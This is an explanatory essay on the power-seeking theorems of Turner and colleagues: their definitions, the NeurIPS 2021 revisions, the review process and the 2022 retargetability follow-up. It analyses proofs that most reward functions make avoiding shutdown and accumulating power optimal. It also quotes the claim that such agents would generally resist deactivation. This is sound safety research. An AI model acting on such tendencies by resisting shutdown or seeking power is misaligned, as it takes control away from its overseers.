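# How NeurIPS reviewers and later citing papers treated the theorems that optimal policies tend to seek power

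## What do the power-seeking theorems say?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a purely mathematical paper on whether capable AI agents would tend to seek power. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. The paper studies agents that collect numerical reward in small, fully specified environments. It proves that in many of these environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. It also proves that, for most reward functions, an agent concerned only with its long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown. A follow-up paper in 2022 dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Words like "most", "optimal" and "power" have narrower technical meanings in this work than in everyday use, and much of the later argument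 depends on those meanings.

### The dispute behind the paper

The worry is older than the paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies, such as self-improvement, "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, illustrates this with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

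Other researchers thought this attributed human motives to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skill in pursuit of a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems have no such instinct unless somebody builds it in. They added that even among intelligent animals, the urge to dominate seems to be linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

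Russell replied in a public comment thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. He argued that nobody has to build the instinct in. In his toy environment, the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that designers would have to be foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective, and compared this to building cars without brakes, which would also kill people. Zador questioned how general the example was, guessing that the scenarios in which killing humans is the best plan come "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share.

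Russell and Zador were partly addressing different questions. Russell made a correct statement about one environment, which he had set up to make the statement correct. Zador guessed at a proportion without saying what to count to check it. Turner and colleagues studied the proportion by holding the environment fixed, varying the goal, and asking for how many goals the power-seeking action is best.

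*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* aims to clarify this dispute. On the sceptical side, it also cites a recorded conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), and Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell's complaint, which is broader than anthropomorphism, is that four fallacies lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions of every kind.

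### Agents, goals and the measure called POWER

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in the 2021 paper it represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. For a given reward function and discount rate, an optimal policy collects at least as much discounted reward as any other policy.

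Two kinds of state matter for the theorems. In a terminal state, every action leads straight back to the same state, so the agent can never leave. The paper uses terminal states to model shutdown. A 1-cycle is a state where the agent can stay forever by choosing the right action, though other actions may let it leave. Every terminal state is a 1-cycle, but a robot that can either stand still or walk away is in a 1-cycle that isn't terminal.

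For "power", Turner and colleagues borrow what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many different ends, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most ends have become harder to reach. Their measure, which they write in capitals, turns that into an average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

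Here s is the state whose power is being measured, and R is a reward function. V(s, γ) is the optimal value for R, meaning the expected discounted total reward that the best policy for R collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent couldn't control. The remaining rewards begin one step later and have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. It also keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. (At γ = 1, the paper uses the limit, which it shows to exist.) The E is an average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution that whoever applies the formula has to choose.

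The paper's small example makes the formula concrete. Let every state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

In a terminal state, the agent receives the same reward x at every step and can't change it. The average of x is 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

In the next example, the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there forever. For each reward function, the best policy settles in whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two uniformly drawn rewards averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

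The third case is more awkward. The agent can stay where it is and receive x, or step over to a neighbour that pays y, but the neighbour sends it straight back. If x is the larger number, the agent stays. If y is larger, the best it can do is alternate, collecting y, x, y, x and so on, which comes to a weighted average of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). One expression covers both cases: the larger of x and y, plus γx, all divided by 1 + γ. Averaging over the random draws gives

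POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which is 7/12 at γ = 1. That lies between the 1/2 of the dead end and the 2/3 of the state with two lasting options, and it seems the right verdict for an agent that can enjoy the better option only every other step. As γ falls towards 0 the figure climbs back to 2/3, because for an agent that counts only the next step, being thrown back afterwards costs nothing.

A state's POWER is at most the expected value of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. It reaches this bound if the agent can move from that state to any state in one step and then stay there.

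Information-theoretic empowerment was an existing measure of power that could have been used instead. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about n steps from now. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

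"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" measures power by assuming the agent follows the best policy, and it acknowledges an odd consequence. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can buy a ticket counts as having the power to win. An appendix sketches an alternative measure that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Its example has five end states, two of which can each be reached only through a single action hidden among an astronomically large number of others. With uniform rewards and full patience, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. The main theorems use the original measure, which assumes the best policy.

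One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares individual actions and doesn't classify agents as power-seeking or not, because an agent can gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next.

The ordering of the POWER values 1/2, 7/12 and 2/3 depends on the assumption that every state is equally likely to be rewarding, which a sceptic can reject. If all the probability is instead on one reward function, which assigns 1 to the terminal state and 0 to every other state, the terminal state has the highest POWER.

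### Swapping rewards, and what "most" means

The paper's way round this problem is a symmetry argument, and it is the best idea in it.

In a simple example, an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single end state, shutdown. Going right leads to a junction where the agent can choose between two other end states, B and C. It can't leave any of the three once it arrives. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so any reward it collects before reaching an end state makes no difference.

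If going left is strictly better under a reward function, shutdown must have a higher reward than both B and C. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and B, while leaving C unchanged, gives B the highest reward and makes going right strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different functions that favour going left can't turn into the same function that favours going right. The reward functions that favour going left therefore can't outnumber those that favour going right.

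It can easily be smaller. Suppose the reward is 1 on a single end state and 0 on the others. Moving the 1 around gives three versions:

| Where the reward of 1 sits | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Left |
| B | Right |
| C | Right |

Only one of the three rows favours shutdown. The other two favour going right, and the extra one is the last row, which stays the same when shutdown and B are swapped. Three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in six ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in two of them.

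The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that one can make by moving its rewards between states. (Strictly, the orbit in the table also includes versions that put the 1 on the fork or on the junction. The agent only passes through those states, so all three end states are then equally good and neither direction is better.) Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as "voting" between two options. When they write that one option is better for most reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, that option is strictly better under at least as many members as the other is.

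That definition is stronger than it sounds in one respect and weaker in another. It is stronger because it covers every reward function: for any that makes shutdown optimal, at least as many of its rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown. The same reasoning applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which can also be rearranged. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, rearranging the distribution leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and the comparison becomes an ordinary statement about probability. In the example, going right is then optimal with probability 2/3.

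The weakness is that "at least as many" permits a tie. A reward function that assigns the same reward everywhere is the only member of its orbit, and it favors neither side. Several of the theorems have an extra clause under which the reverse inequality fails, but this guarantees only that at least one orbit has a strict majority. The comparisons are also pairwise. Most distributions give the dead end less POWER than the alternating state, and most give the alternating state less than the state with two lasting options. These two majorities need not consist of the same distributions, so the proof doesn't establish that most distributions agree on the whole ranking.

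The count gives every reward function in an orbit the same weight, though *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes in a footnote that some may be more likely than others to end up in an actual system. Designers don't choose reward functions by randomly permuting rewards among states. So if two-thirds of the reward functions in an orbit favor resisting shutdown, it doesn't follow that the next system has a two-in-three chance of resisting it.

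### Three results and their conditions

The fork example works because the right side contains a copy of the left side, meaning that some swap of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The paper's theorems differ mainly in what has to be copied.

**Keeping options open.** Proposition 6.9 compares two actions by the complete futures they make available, where a future records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the futures available after one action (the wider one) include a copy of those available after the other (the narrower one). If the agent can't return to the present state after taking the narrower action, the wider action leads to at least as much POWER under most distributions. The wider action is optimal for most reward functions under a different condition, which is that the agent can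 reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of the two actions, or an equivalent one, in the present state. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate, however patient or impatient the agent is.

Turner gave an everyday example in a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say "I hate you". If you ask for a lift, you can still do everything you could have done after saying "I hate you", and you also have the option of the lift. The paper uses the example of a robot in a room with a vase. The proposition suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it would only remove options.

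The proof requires the wider branch to contain an exact copy of the narrower branch's possibilities. If a single possibility on the narrower branch has no counterpart on the wider one, the proof fails, even when the wider branch offers a thousand more possibilities. Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in the interview, and the paper acknowledges that few environments will meet it. Turner suspected that a near-copy would support a slightly weaker conclusion, but had no proof.

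Theorem 6.13 applies more broadly because it considers only where the agent ends up. It concerns average-optimal policies, which maximise long-run average reward, so only the pattern in which the agent finally settles matters, such as staying in one state for ever or going round a loop. Most reward functions favour ending up in one set of these patterns over another if two conditions hold: the first set contains a copy of the second, and the remaining patterns that could be best for some reward function share no states with either set.

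This condition is much easier to meet, because reinforcement learning environments tend to have repeated structure. If a robot can walk between three similar rooms, the patterns available in one room are copies of those available in the next, and two rooms together contain a copy of the third. Irregular randomness in the environment can break the match, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

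The theorem describes where average-optimal agents tend to end up but not which actions they take to get there, and the action more likely to be optimal can lead to a state with less POWER. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend an extra step upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot. The upgrade increases the person's power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to go there at once. An appendix to the paper gives a formal counterpart: one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet when rewards are uniformly distributed, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues use this example to show that the claim that optimal policies tend to seek power isn't true by definition.

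This problem does not arise at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set is then average-optimal for most reward functions, and it also tends to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

The restriction to average reward also matters. *From single choice to successive choices*, a LessWrong summary of the theorem, cautions that the result covers all distributions only for agents that never care about rewards along the way. This is a little too strict, since Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate where an exact copy exists, but it is right about the results that apply most widely. The paper shows that an action which strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. It does not prove that the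 action also stays optimal for most reward functions.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. It applies to any state in which the agent could stay forever, provided the agent could also reach at least one other such state. In each orbit, at least as many reward functions favour settling elsewhere as favour settling in that state. If there is a third such state, it is no longer true that, in every orbit, at least as many favour settling in the original state as favour settling elsewhere.

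The corollary implies only that most reward functions don't make it optimal to stay in the chosen state forever. The agent may still pass through it, as a robot might cross the middle of a room. But an agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so tending not to stay in one means tending not to enter it. Turner and colleagues use this step to get from a fact about counting to the claim that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

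"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the theorems with Pac-Man, minus its usual scoring. If the player goes left, a ghost catches it and the game ends on one "game over" screen, while going right keeps many other screens and loops reachable. For any reward function that makes it best to die immediately, swapping two of the rewards gives another that makes it best to survive and reach, say, the screen for dying on level 53.

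Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out a weakness in this argument. It requires the final screens to differ, for instance because each shows the board as it stood when the game ended. Turner agreed that if every game instead ended on an identical screen showing only "game over", average-optimal policies would have no particular tendency to stay alive. Every policy would lead to that screen and remain there forever, so all would have the same long-run average reward. Filan remarked that perfectly far-sighted agents look like a bad model in that case, because one wouldn't expect a capable agent to become indifferent to dying over a detail of the display. Turner agreed with that too, and proposed looking instead at agents that care a great deal about the future without ignoring the present.

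This point seems more serious than the Pac-Man example suggests. The corollary depends on the number of states, and whoever writes the model decides what counts as a separate state. For a real machine, it isn't obvious whether "switched off" is one state or a vast number, one for each condition the world might be in when someone turns the machine off. The paper models shutdown as a state that no other state follows, and the result depends on that choice.

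### How far the results reach

The theorems largely support Russell against the charge of anthropomorphism. The proofs don't assume that the agent has a survival instinct, yet in the environments they cover, more reward functions favor avoiding shutdown than favor shutting down. LeCun claimed that designers would choose objectives with safeguards in them, and the theorems can't show whether they will, because they only count how many permutations of a reward function favor each outcome. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and add only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

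In the discussion section of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and his coauthors go beyond their proofs. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they expect the main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs. They say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why a policy that seeks POWER takes power from others. They also leave open whether a more complicated environment, with many more swaps of the right kind, makes the majorities larger, though Turner reported a newer result in that direction on AXRP.

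The agents in the theorems see the whole state of their world and act optimally in it. Turner and Tadepalli noted when introducing the 2022 follow-up that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. The 2021 paper ends with a similar warning that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

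## What did the NeurIPS 2021 reviewers question, and how did the paper change?

Turner and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2019 and the seventh, the version submitted to NeurIPS, on 1 June 2021. NeurIPS scheduled the release of reviews for 3 August and decisions for 28 September, with revised texts due by 26 October. The eighth version appeared that October. The reviews of this paper were not available, so the evidence for what changed is the text itself.

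The text rarely shows who prompted a change. Turner and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers and 29 named people in the acknowledgments, and readers were arguing with Turner online during the same months. For most of the changes described here, we can say only that they were made during the review period.

### What had changed before the reviews

Before submitting to the conference, the group stopped presenting its boldest claim, that optimal, farsighted agents will usually acquire resources, as a proven result. In the second version of the paper, the claim was the upshot of a theorem. By June 2021 it was a conjecture, which the group introduced as an extrapolation from its results, and it is still a conjecture in the published paper.

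Meanwhile, the proven results had become more general. The early results assumed that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The June version removed that assumption by counting rearrangements of rewards instead.

Some of the paper's caution also predates the NeurIPS 2021 reviews. The June version already ended with the warnings that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power. It also described the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, as hard to satisfy.

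### What a spotlight meant in 2021

Paper Copilot's *neurips 2021 statistics* lists 9,122 submissions, of which the conference accepted 2,334, or 25.6%. These were 2,019 ordinary posters, 260 spotlights and 55 orals, the highest category. About one submission in 35, and one accepted paper in nine, received a spotlight. Synced (2021) counted ten more accepted papers and reported almost the same rates, 26% accepted and 3% spotlights.

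Spotlight papers had an average reviewer score of 7.0, against 6.3 for posters and 7.6 for orals. But individual spotlights averaged from 5.5 to 8.3 and individual posters from 4.6 to 8.0, so many posters outscored many spotlights. The *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*, from the website that hosted the reviewing, notes that the program chairs, the researchers in charge of selection, modified some decisions. During this calibration, the area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, often had to move papers between spotlight and poster.

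NeurIPS (2021) tested how repeatable these choices were by giving a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees each, neither of which knew about the other. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, one set of committees recommended 25 for spotlights and the other set recommended 23. Each set rejected 13 of the other's spotlight choices, more than half. Counting orals as well, the two sets chose 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common.

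So a spotlight shows that one committee was enthusiastic, but it is weak evidence that a second set of reviewers would have liked the paper as much, or even accepted it. The enthusiasm still matters here because a paper motivated by the risk of AI seeking power had passed the ordinary review for technical work. The conference listed Turner and colleagues' paper under theory and under reinforcement learning and planning, not under a heading reserved for safety.

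### From "most prior beliefs" to "most reward functions"

The most visible revision is to the abstract's main claim. In June, Turner and colleagues wrote that for "most prior beliefs" about the agent's goal, "one should expect" optimal policies to seek power in the environments covered. In the published abstract, they write that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in these environments.

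A prior belief here is a probability distribution over reward functions, representing what somebody thinks the agent's goal might be before watching it act. The theorems do apply to such distributions, so the June wording had a basis in the mathematics. But "most" counts the beliefs in an orbit, and a particular person's belief can be an exception. In the fork with shutdown on the left and end states B and C on the right, somebody might know that only shutdown is rewarded. The orbit of that belief also contains certainty that only B is rewarded and certainty that only C is, so "most" of the three beliefs imply that the agent will avoid shutdown. The person who knows that the reward is on shutdown should still expect the agent to go left.

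The theorems don't establish what to expect given the beliefs people actually hold, though a reader of the June abstract could easily have taken "one should expect" that way. The new wording refers to reward functions rather than expectation. It loses little generality, because certainty about one reward function is itself a distribution, so a result that covers all distributions also covers individual reward functions.

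In the discussion section of the published paper, Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where their conditions hold. They then grant that people do have prior information about what designers want.

The revision also adds a footnote conceding that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice. That concession is correct and well placed for someone reading the definitions, but someone who reads only the abstract won't see it. Although the new abstract is an improvement, its readers could still easily take "most reward functions" to mean most of the goals a real system might have.

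### From Blackwell-optimal to average-optimal policies

The revision also narrows the kind of agent that the main results cover. In June the group stated several conclusions about Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. An agent with such a policy is extremely patient, but it still collects extra reward along the way when doing so doesn't reduce later reward. The published paper makes these claims about average-optimal policies instead, which ignore any reward collected before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. If two routes lead to the same end state and only one includes a one-off reward of 5, a Blackwell-optimal policy must take the route with the reward, while an average-optimal policy can take either.

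The substitution matters when several end states tie for the highest reward. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, but only Blackwell optimality breaks such ties by the rewards along the way, which can reverse the count.

A small example, which isn't in the paper, shows how. At a fork, going left leads straight to shutdown. Going right leads through two corridor states, one after the other, and then to a choice between end states B and C. The agent can't leave shutdown, B or C once it arrives. There are six states in all. Put a reward of 1 on five of them and 0 on the sixth, and move the 0 around:

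| Where the 0 sits | Blackwell-optimal choice | Average-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Either | Either |
| First corridor state | Left | Either |
| Second corridor state | Left | Either |
| Shutdown | Right | Right |
| B | Either | Either |
| C | Either | Either |

When the 0 is in the corridor, all three end states give a reward of 1 forever, so the long-run average is the same whichever one the agent reaches. But the agent loses one unit of reward by passing through the corridor, so a Blackwell-optimal policy goes straight to shutdown. Under Blackwell optimality, two members of this orbit therefore favour shutdown and only one favours avoiding it. Under average optimality, one member favours avoiding shutdown and none favours shutdown.

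Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, would therefore be false if stated for Blackwell-optimal policies, because it has to hold in every orbit. In the June version, the group wrote that this corollary "proves that Blackwell optimal policies tend to not go left" in Pac-Man, where left means immediate death. The published sentence is about average-optimal policies, which the corollary covers.

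How much this matters depends on the rewards. If they are drawn at random from a continuous range, ties have probability zero and the two kinds of policy end up in the same place. But people who write reward functions by hand often use only a few values, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which makes ties common.

After the correction, the published theorems hold for average-optimal players, but a Blackwell-optimal player is closer to what most people mean by a far-sighted agent. In Filan's example of identical "game over" screens, an average-optimal player doesn't care when it dies, whereas a Blackwell-optimal player still cares about the reward it can collect before then. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect average optimality with optimality at discount rates near 1.

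### The vase, and a rule for choosing between actions

In June, the group wrote that Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in the room. In the published version, they wrote that optimal policies tend to avoid *immediately* breaking it.

The proposition doesn't show that the vase survives, because a robot that leaves it alone for the moment can still break it a step later. If the robot can do everything else equally well whether or not the vase is broken, each state has a twin that differs only in the condition of the vase. Swapping the rewards within each pair turns every reward function that makes an intact vase the best final outcome into one that makes a broken vase the best, and the reverse. So neither final outcome can be best for a majority of these reward functions.

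This change can be traced at least partly to an online discussion. While the June version was current, a reader put the swapping argument to Turner, who replied that the claim was underspecified and should have been that most agents will not break the vase immediately. A NeurIPS reviewer may have noticed the same problem, but the discussion is enough to explain the edit.

The same discussion covered a more substantial addition to the paper. Theorem 6.13 is about where average-optimal agents end up, and the June version didn't state a general rule for inferring from this what they do at a given moment. Turner gave the critic such a rule and agreed that the paper needed it. The published version includes the rule, which applies to forks where two actions lead to separate sets of final patterns.

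This makes the theorem much easier to use. Shutdown always meets the separateness requirement, because a machine that is off for good can't reach any of the states that a running machine can settle into. For other choices, such as whether to gather resources first or go straight to the goal, readers can now check whether the options are separate. They often aren't, because an agent that gathers resources first can still reach the same final states as one that doesn't.

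### Which environments the theorems cover

The June version contained a remark that randomly generated MDPs rarely meet the theorems' conditions. The revision replaces it with an argument that the environments people care about are not random.

The remark was correct, because the theorems need exact copies, and no two parts of the environment will match exactly if every transition probability is an independent random number.

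Turner and colleagues now argue that reinforcement learning environments tend to be spatially regular and to factorise, meaning that a few separate variables describe each state. In their example of three similar rooms, one variable records which room the robot is in and another records its position within that room. Changing only the room number turns each pattern of movement in one room into the matching pattern in another. This provides the copies the theorem requires without a state-by-state search for a suitable swap.

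The newer argument is more useful because robots aren't deployed in randomly generated MDPs. But the older remark was still useful because it showed how special the required structure is. Zador's complaint in the 2019 debate was about proportions, and a sceptic could reasonably ask what proportion of environments the theorems apply to. They apply to almost none of the MDPs with random transition probabilities. They may apply to a large proportion of the environments that people build and study, but the paper supports this with examples rather than a count. The two statements are compatible, and the paper would have been more informative if it had included both.

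Real rooms are also never exact copies of one another. One might have a heavier door, or a patch of floor where the wheels slip. The published discussion expresses the hope that later work will prove results about sets that are "almost similar". Until then, the argument from regularity strictly applies only to the idealised rooms.

### An appendix for agents that don't act optimally

The revision also added an appendix that measures power by the best policy the agent knows about. The original measure is the special case where the agent always knows an optimal policy.

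The difference can change which state counts as more powerful. In the appendix's example, the agent first chooses between two junctions. The left one leads easily to two of the five end states, and the right one leads to the other three, two of which are hard to find. With uniform rewards and full patience, the original measure gives the right junction a POWER of 3/4 and the left junction 2/3. An agent that hasn't found how to reach those two end states can get only one on the right, worth 1/2 on average, but still has two on the left, worth 2/3, so it would seek power by going left.

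Turner and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind can also gain power without moving, by learning more about its surroundings. This is closer to the ordinary idea that knowledge is power than the original definition, which assumes an optimal agent that already knows everything relevant.

The appendix complicates the central claim more than it extends it. It gives a definition and an example, but no theorem that agents with limited knowledge tend to seek power in either sense. And if an all-knowing agent and one with limited knowledge can disagree about which state in the same environment gives them more power, results about the first don't automatically carry over to the second. The group's 2022 follow-up takes a different approach to non-optimal agents, based on how a decision procedure responds when its goal changes.

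### How the abstract describes the sceptics

The abstract opens by contrasting two groups of researchers. In the June version, the second group "are skeptical" that reinforcement learning agents would seek power, while in the proceedings version they "point out" that such agents need not have human-like power-seeking instincts.

The phrase "point out" in the published abstract implies that LeCun and Zador's premise about instincts is true. The theorems don't depend on its being false. The phrase also describes the disagreement better, because the remaining dispute is about how often goals and environments combine to make seeking power the best plan.

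The first sentence of the proceedings abstract also describes agents as pursuing "the objectives we specify for them". This is true of an optimal policy, which by definition maximizes the specified reward. But the policy that training produces may not aim at reward at all, so applying the description to trained systems requires an assumption that the theorems don't test.

### What acceptance certifies

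When NeurIPS accepts a theory paper, a small group of reviewers and an area chair have judged that its results are correct as far as they could tell, new, and interesting to people in the field. On the submission checklist, Turner and colleagues confirmed that they had stated all their assumptions and given complete proofs, both in an appendix. Asked about possible harms, they wrote that the theory might somehow help future researchers build agents that disempower humans, but that they thought the benefits of understanding the risk were greater.

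The conference's experiment gives some idea of how far to trust the committees' decisions. The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. They would have disagreed about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023), a longer account of the experiment, concludes that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review process were repeated, which is similar to the result of a smaller experiment in 2014.

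Much of that disagreement is harmless. NeurIPS surveyed senior reviewers about the papers on which the two committees disagreed, and 48% of the answers described a borderline case with no real dispute. Many good papers are near the acceptance threshold, and which ones are accepted is partly luck. The worrying cases are those in which one committee found a serious problem that the other missed. The chairs' examples include incorrect proofs. NeurIPS finally rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. The survey covers only 99 of the 203 papers, so it can't show how common such misses are.

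This makes acceptance helpful but modest evidence that the proofs, which are the paper's whole content, are correct. Readers can at least inspect the proofs themselves. The online critic who pressed Turner about the vase mostly disputed what the theorems apply to and why that matters, and a correct proof doesn't settle those questions.

Reviewers are even less able to certify what the theorems imply about real machines. The published discussion includes the claim that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theorem behind it concerns a finite model in which shutdown is one inescapable state, and "generally" depends on weighting every rearrangement of rewards equally. Reviewers can check the proof without checking whether any machine resembles the model, or whether its designers would choose rewards in anything like that way. The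 committee had no means of judging the claim about deactivation, so the paper's spotlight is not evidence that the field endorses it.

Reviewers' enthusiasm is also a poor predictor of a paper's later influence. Among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, quality scores had no correlation with the number of citations seven years later.

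## What did the 2022 follow-up prove, and how was it reviewed?

The 2021 theorems assume an agent that sees its whole environment and acts optimally in it. Trained systems rarely do either, so a reader could accept the proofs and still doubt that they had much to do with machine learning. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) set out to remove both assumptions. They found that the swapping argument works for any decision procedure, optimal or not, whose choice moves from one group of outcomes to another when someone rearranges a setting such as its reward function. They call such procedures retargetable.

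### What retargetability means

Suppose a procedure picks one outcome from a list, which we split into two sets, A and B. In Pac-Man, A might contain immediate death, and B the outcomes that the player can reach only by surviving. The procedure has a parameter, θ (theta), which is whatever we can change about it from outside. In most of the paper's examples, θ is a utility function, a list of numbers giving each outcome's value, but it can be anything with parts to rearrange. We write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ.

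The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one rearrangement, φ (phi), with this property for every θ:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Here φ·θ is the parameter θ after the rearrangement φ. The same φ must turn every parameter that makes the procedure favour A into one that makes it favour B. If such a φ exists, then in every orbit (all the rearrangements of one parameter) at least as many members favour B as favour A.

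Theorem 3.6, the central result, uses several rearrangements to get a larger majority. Suppose n rearrangements each turn every A-favouring parameter in the orbit into one that favours B. Suppose also that the procedure accepts all the new parameters, and that no two rearrangements produce the same one, even from different starting parameters. Then at least n times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A.

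The proof is a counting argument. If k members of the orbit favour A, the first rearrangement turns them into k distinct members that favour B, because a rearrangement never turns two different parameters into the same one. Each later rearrangement gives another k, and the condition about overlaps means that none of these appeared before. Together, the n rearrangements give n × k members that favour B.

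The condition about overlaps is easy to miss, and an appendix gives an example where the result fails without it. The example's procedure has three outcomes and six settings, and three of the settings favour death. Two different swaps redirect each of those three settings towards survival. This would give survival a two-to-one majority if the six redirected settings were all different, but they coincide in pairs, so three settings favour survival and three favour death.

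### One outcome against three

Suppose a machine can end up in shutdown or in one of three other outcomes, X, Y and Z. The four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 possible assignments. An optimal chooser picks the outcome worth most. A random chooser ignores the values and picks each outcome with probability 1/4. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that meet a threshold. With a threshold of 5, those are the outcomes worth 10 and 6.

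| Chooser | Settings that favour shutdown | Settings that favour X, Y or Z | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Random | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The optimal chooser picks shutdown in six of the 24 settings, those where shutdown is worth 10. Swapping the values of shutdown and X turns these into six settings where X is worth 10, and swapping shutdown with Y or Z likewise gives six settings where Y or Z is worth 10. No two swaps produce the same setting, so n is 3 and the theorem guarantees that the chooser avoids shutdown in at least 18 settings, which is exactly how many there are.

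In half of the settings, shutdown and one of X, Y and Z are both good enough, and the satisficer is equally likely to pick either. In the other half, shutdown falls below the threshold and the satisficer never picks it. So 12 settings favour the larger set and none strictly favours shutdown, and the theorem's inequality becomes 12 ≥ 3 × 0. Raising the threshold to 8 makes the satisficer identical to the optimal chooser. Lowering it to 2 lets three outcomes qualify, so shutdown's chance is at most 1/3 and all 24 settings favour the larger set.

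Averaged over the 24 settings, all three choosers pick shutdown exactly a quarter of the time. The optimal chooser is certain to pick it in six settings, the satisficer has an even chance of picking it in twelve, and the random chooser has a 1/4 chance in all 24. One would expect this from symmetry alone, because shutdown is one of four outcomes and none of the choosers treats it differently from the others. The majority comes entirely from how many outcomes are on each side.

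Turner and Tadepalli give similar tables for a case with one outcome against two, and write in the caption that two-thirds of the rearrangements strictly favour the larger set for every chooser shown. That is wrong for the satisficer, which strictly favours the larger set in two of the six rearrangements and ties in the other four. The theorem isn't affected, since ties count for neither side, but this means "tends to seek power" can describe a chooser that is indifferent in most of its settings.

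### How large the majorities can get

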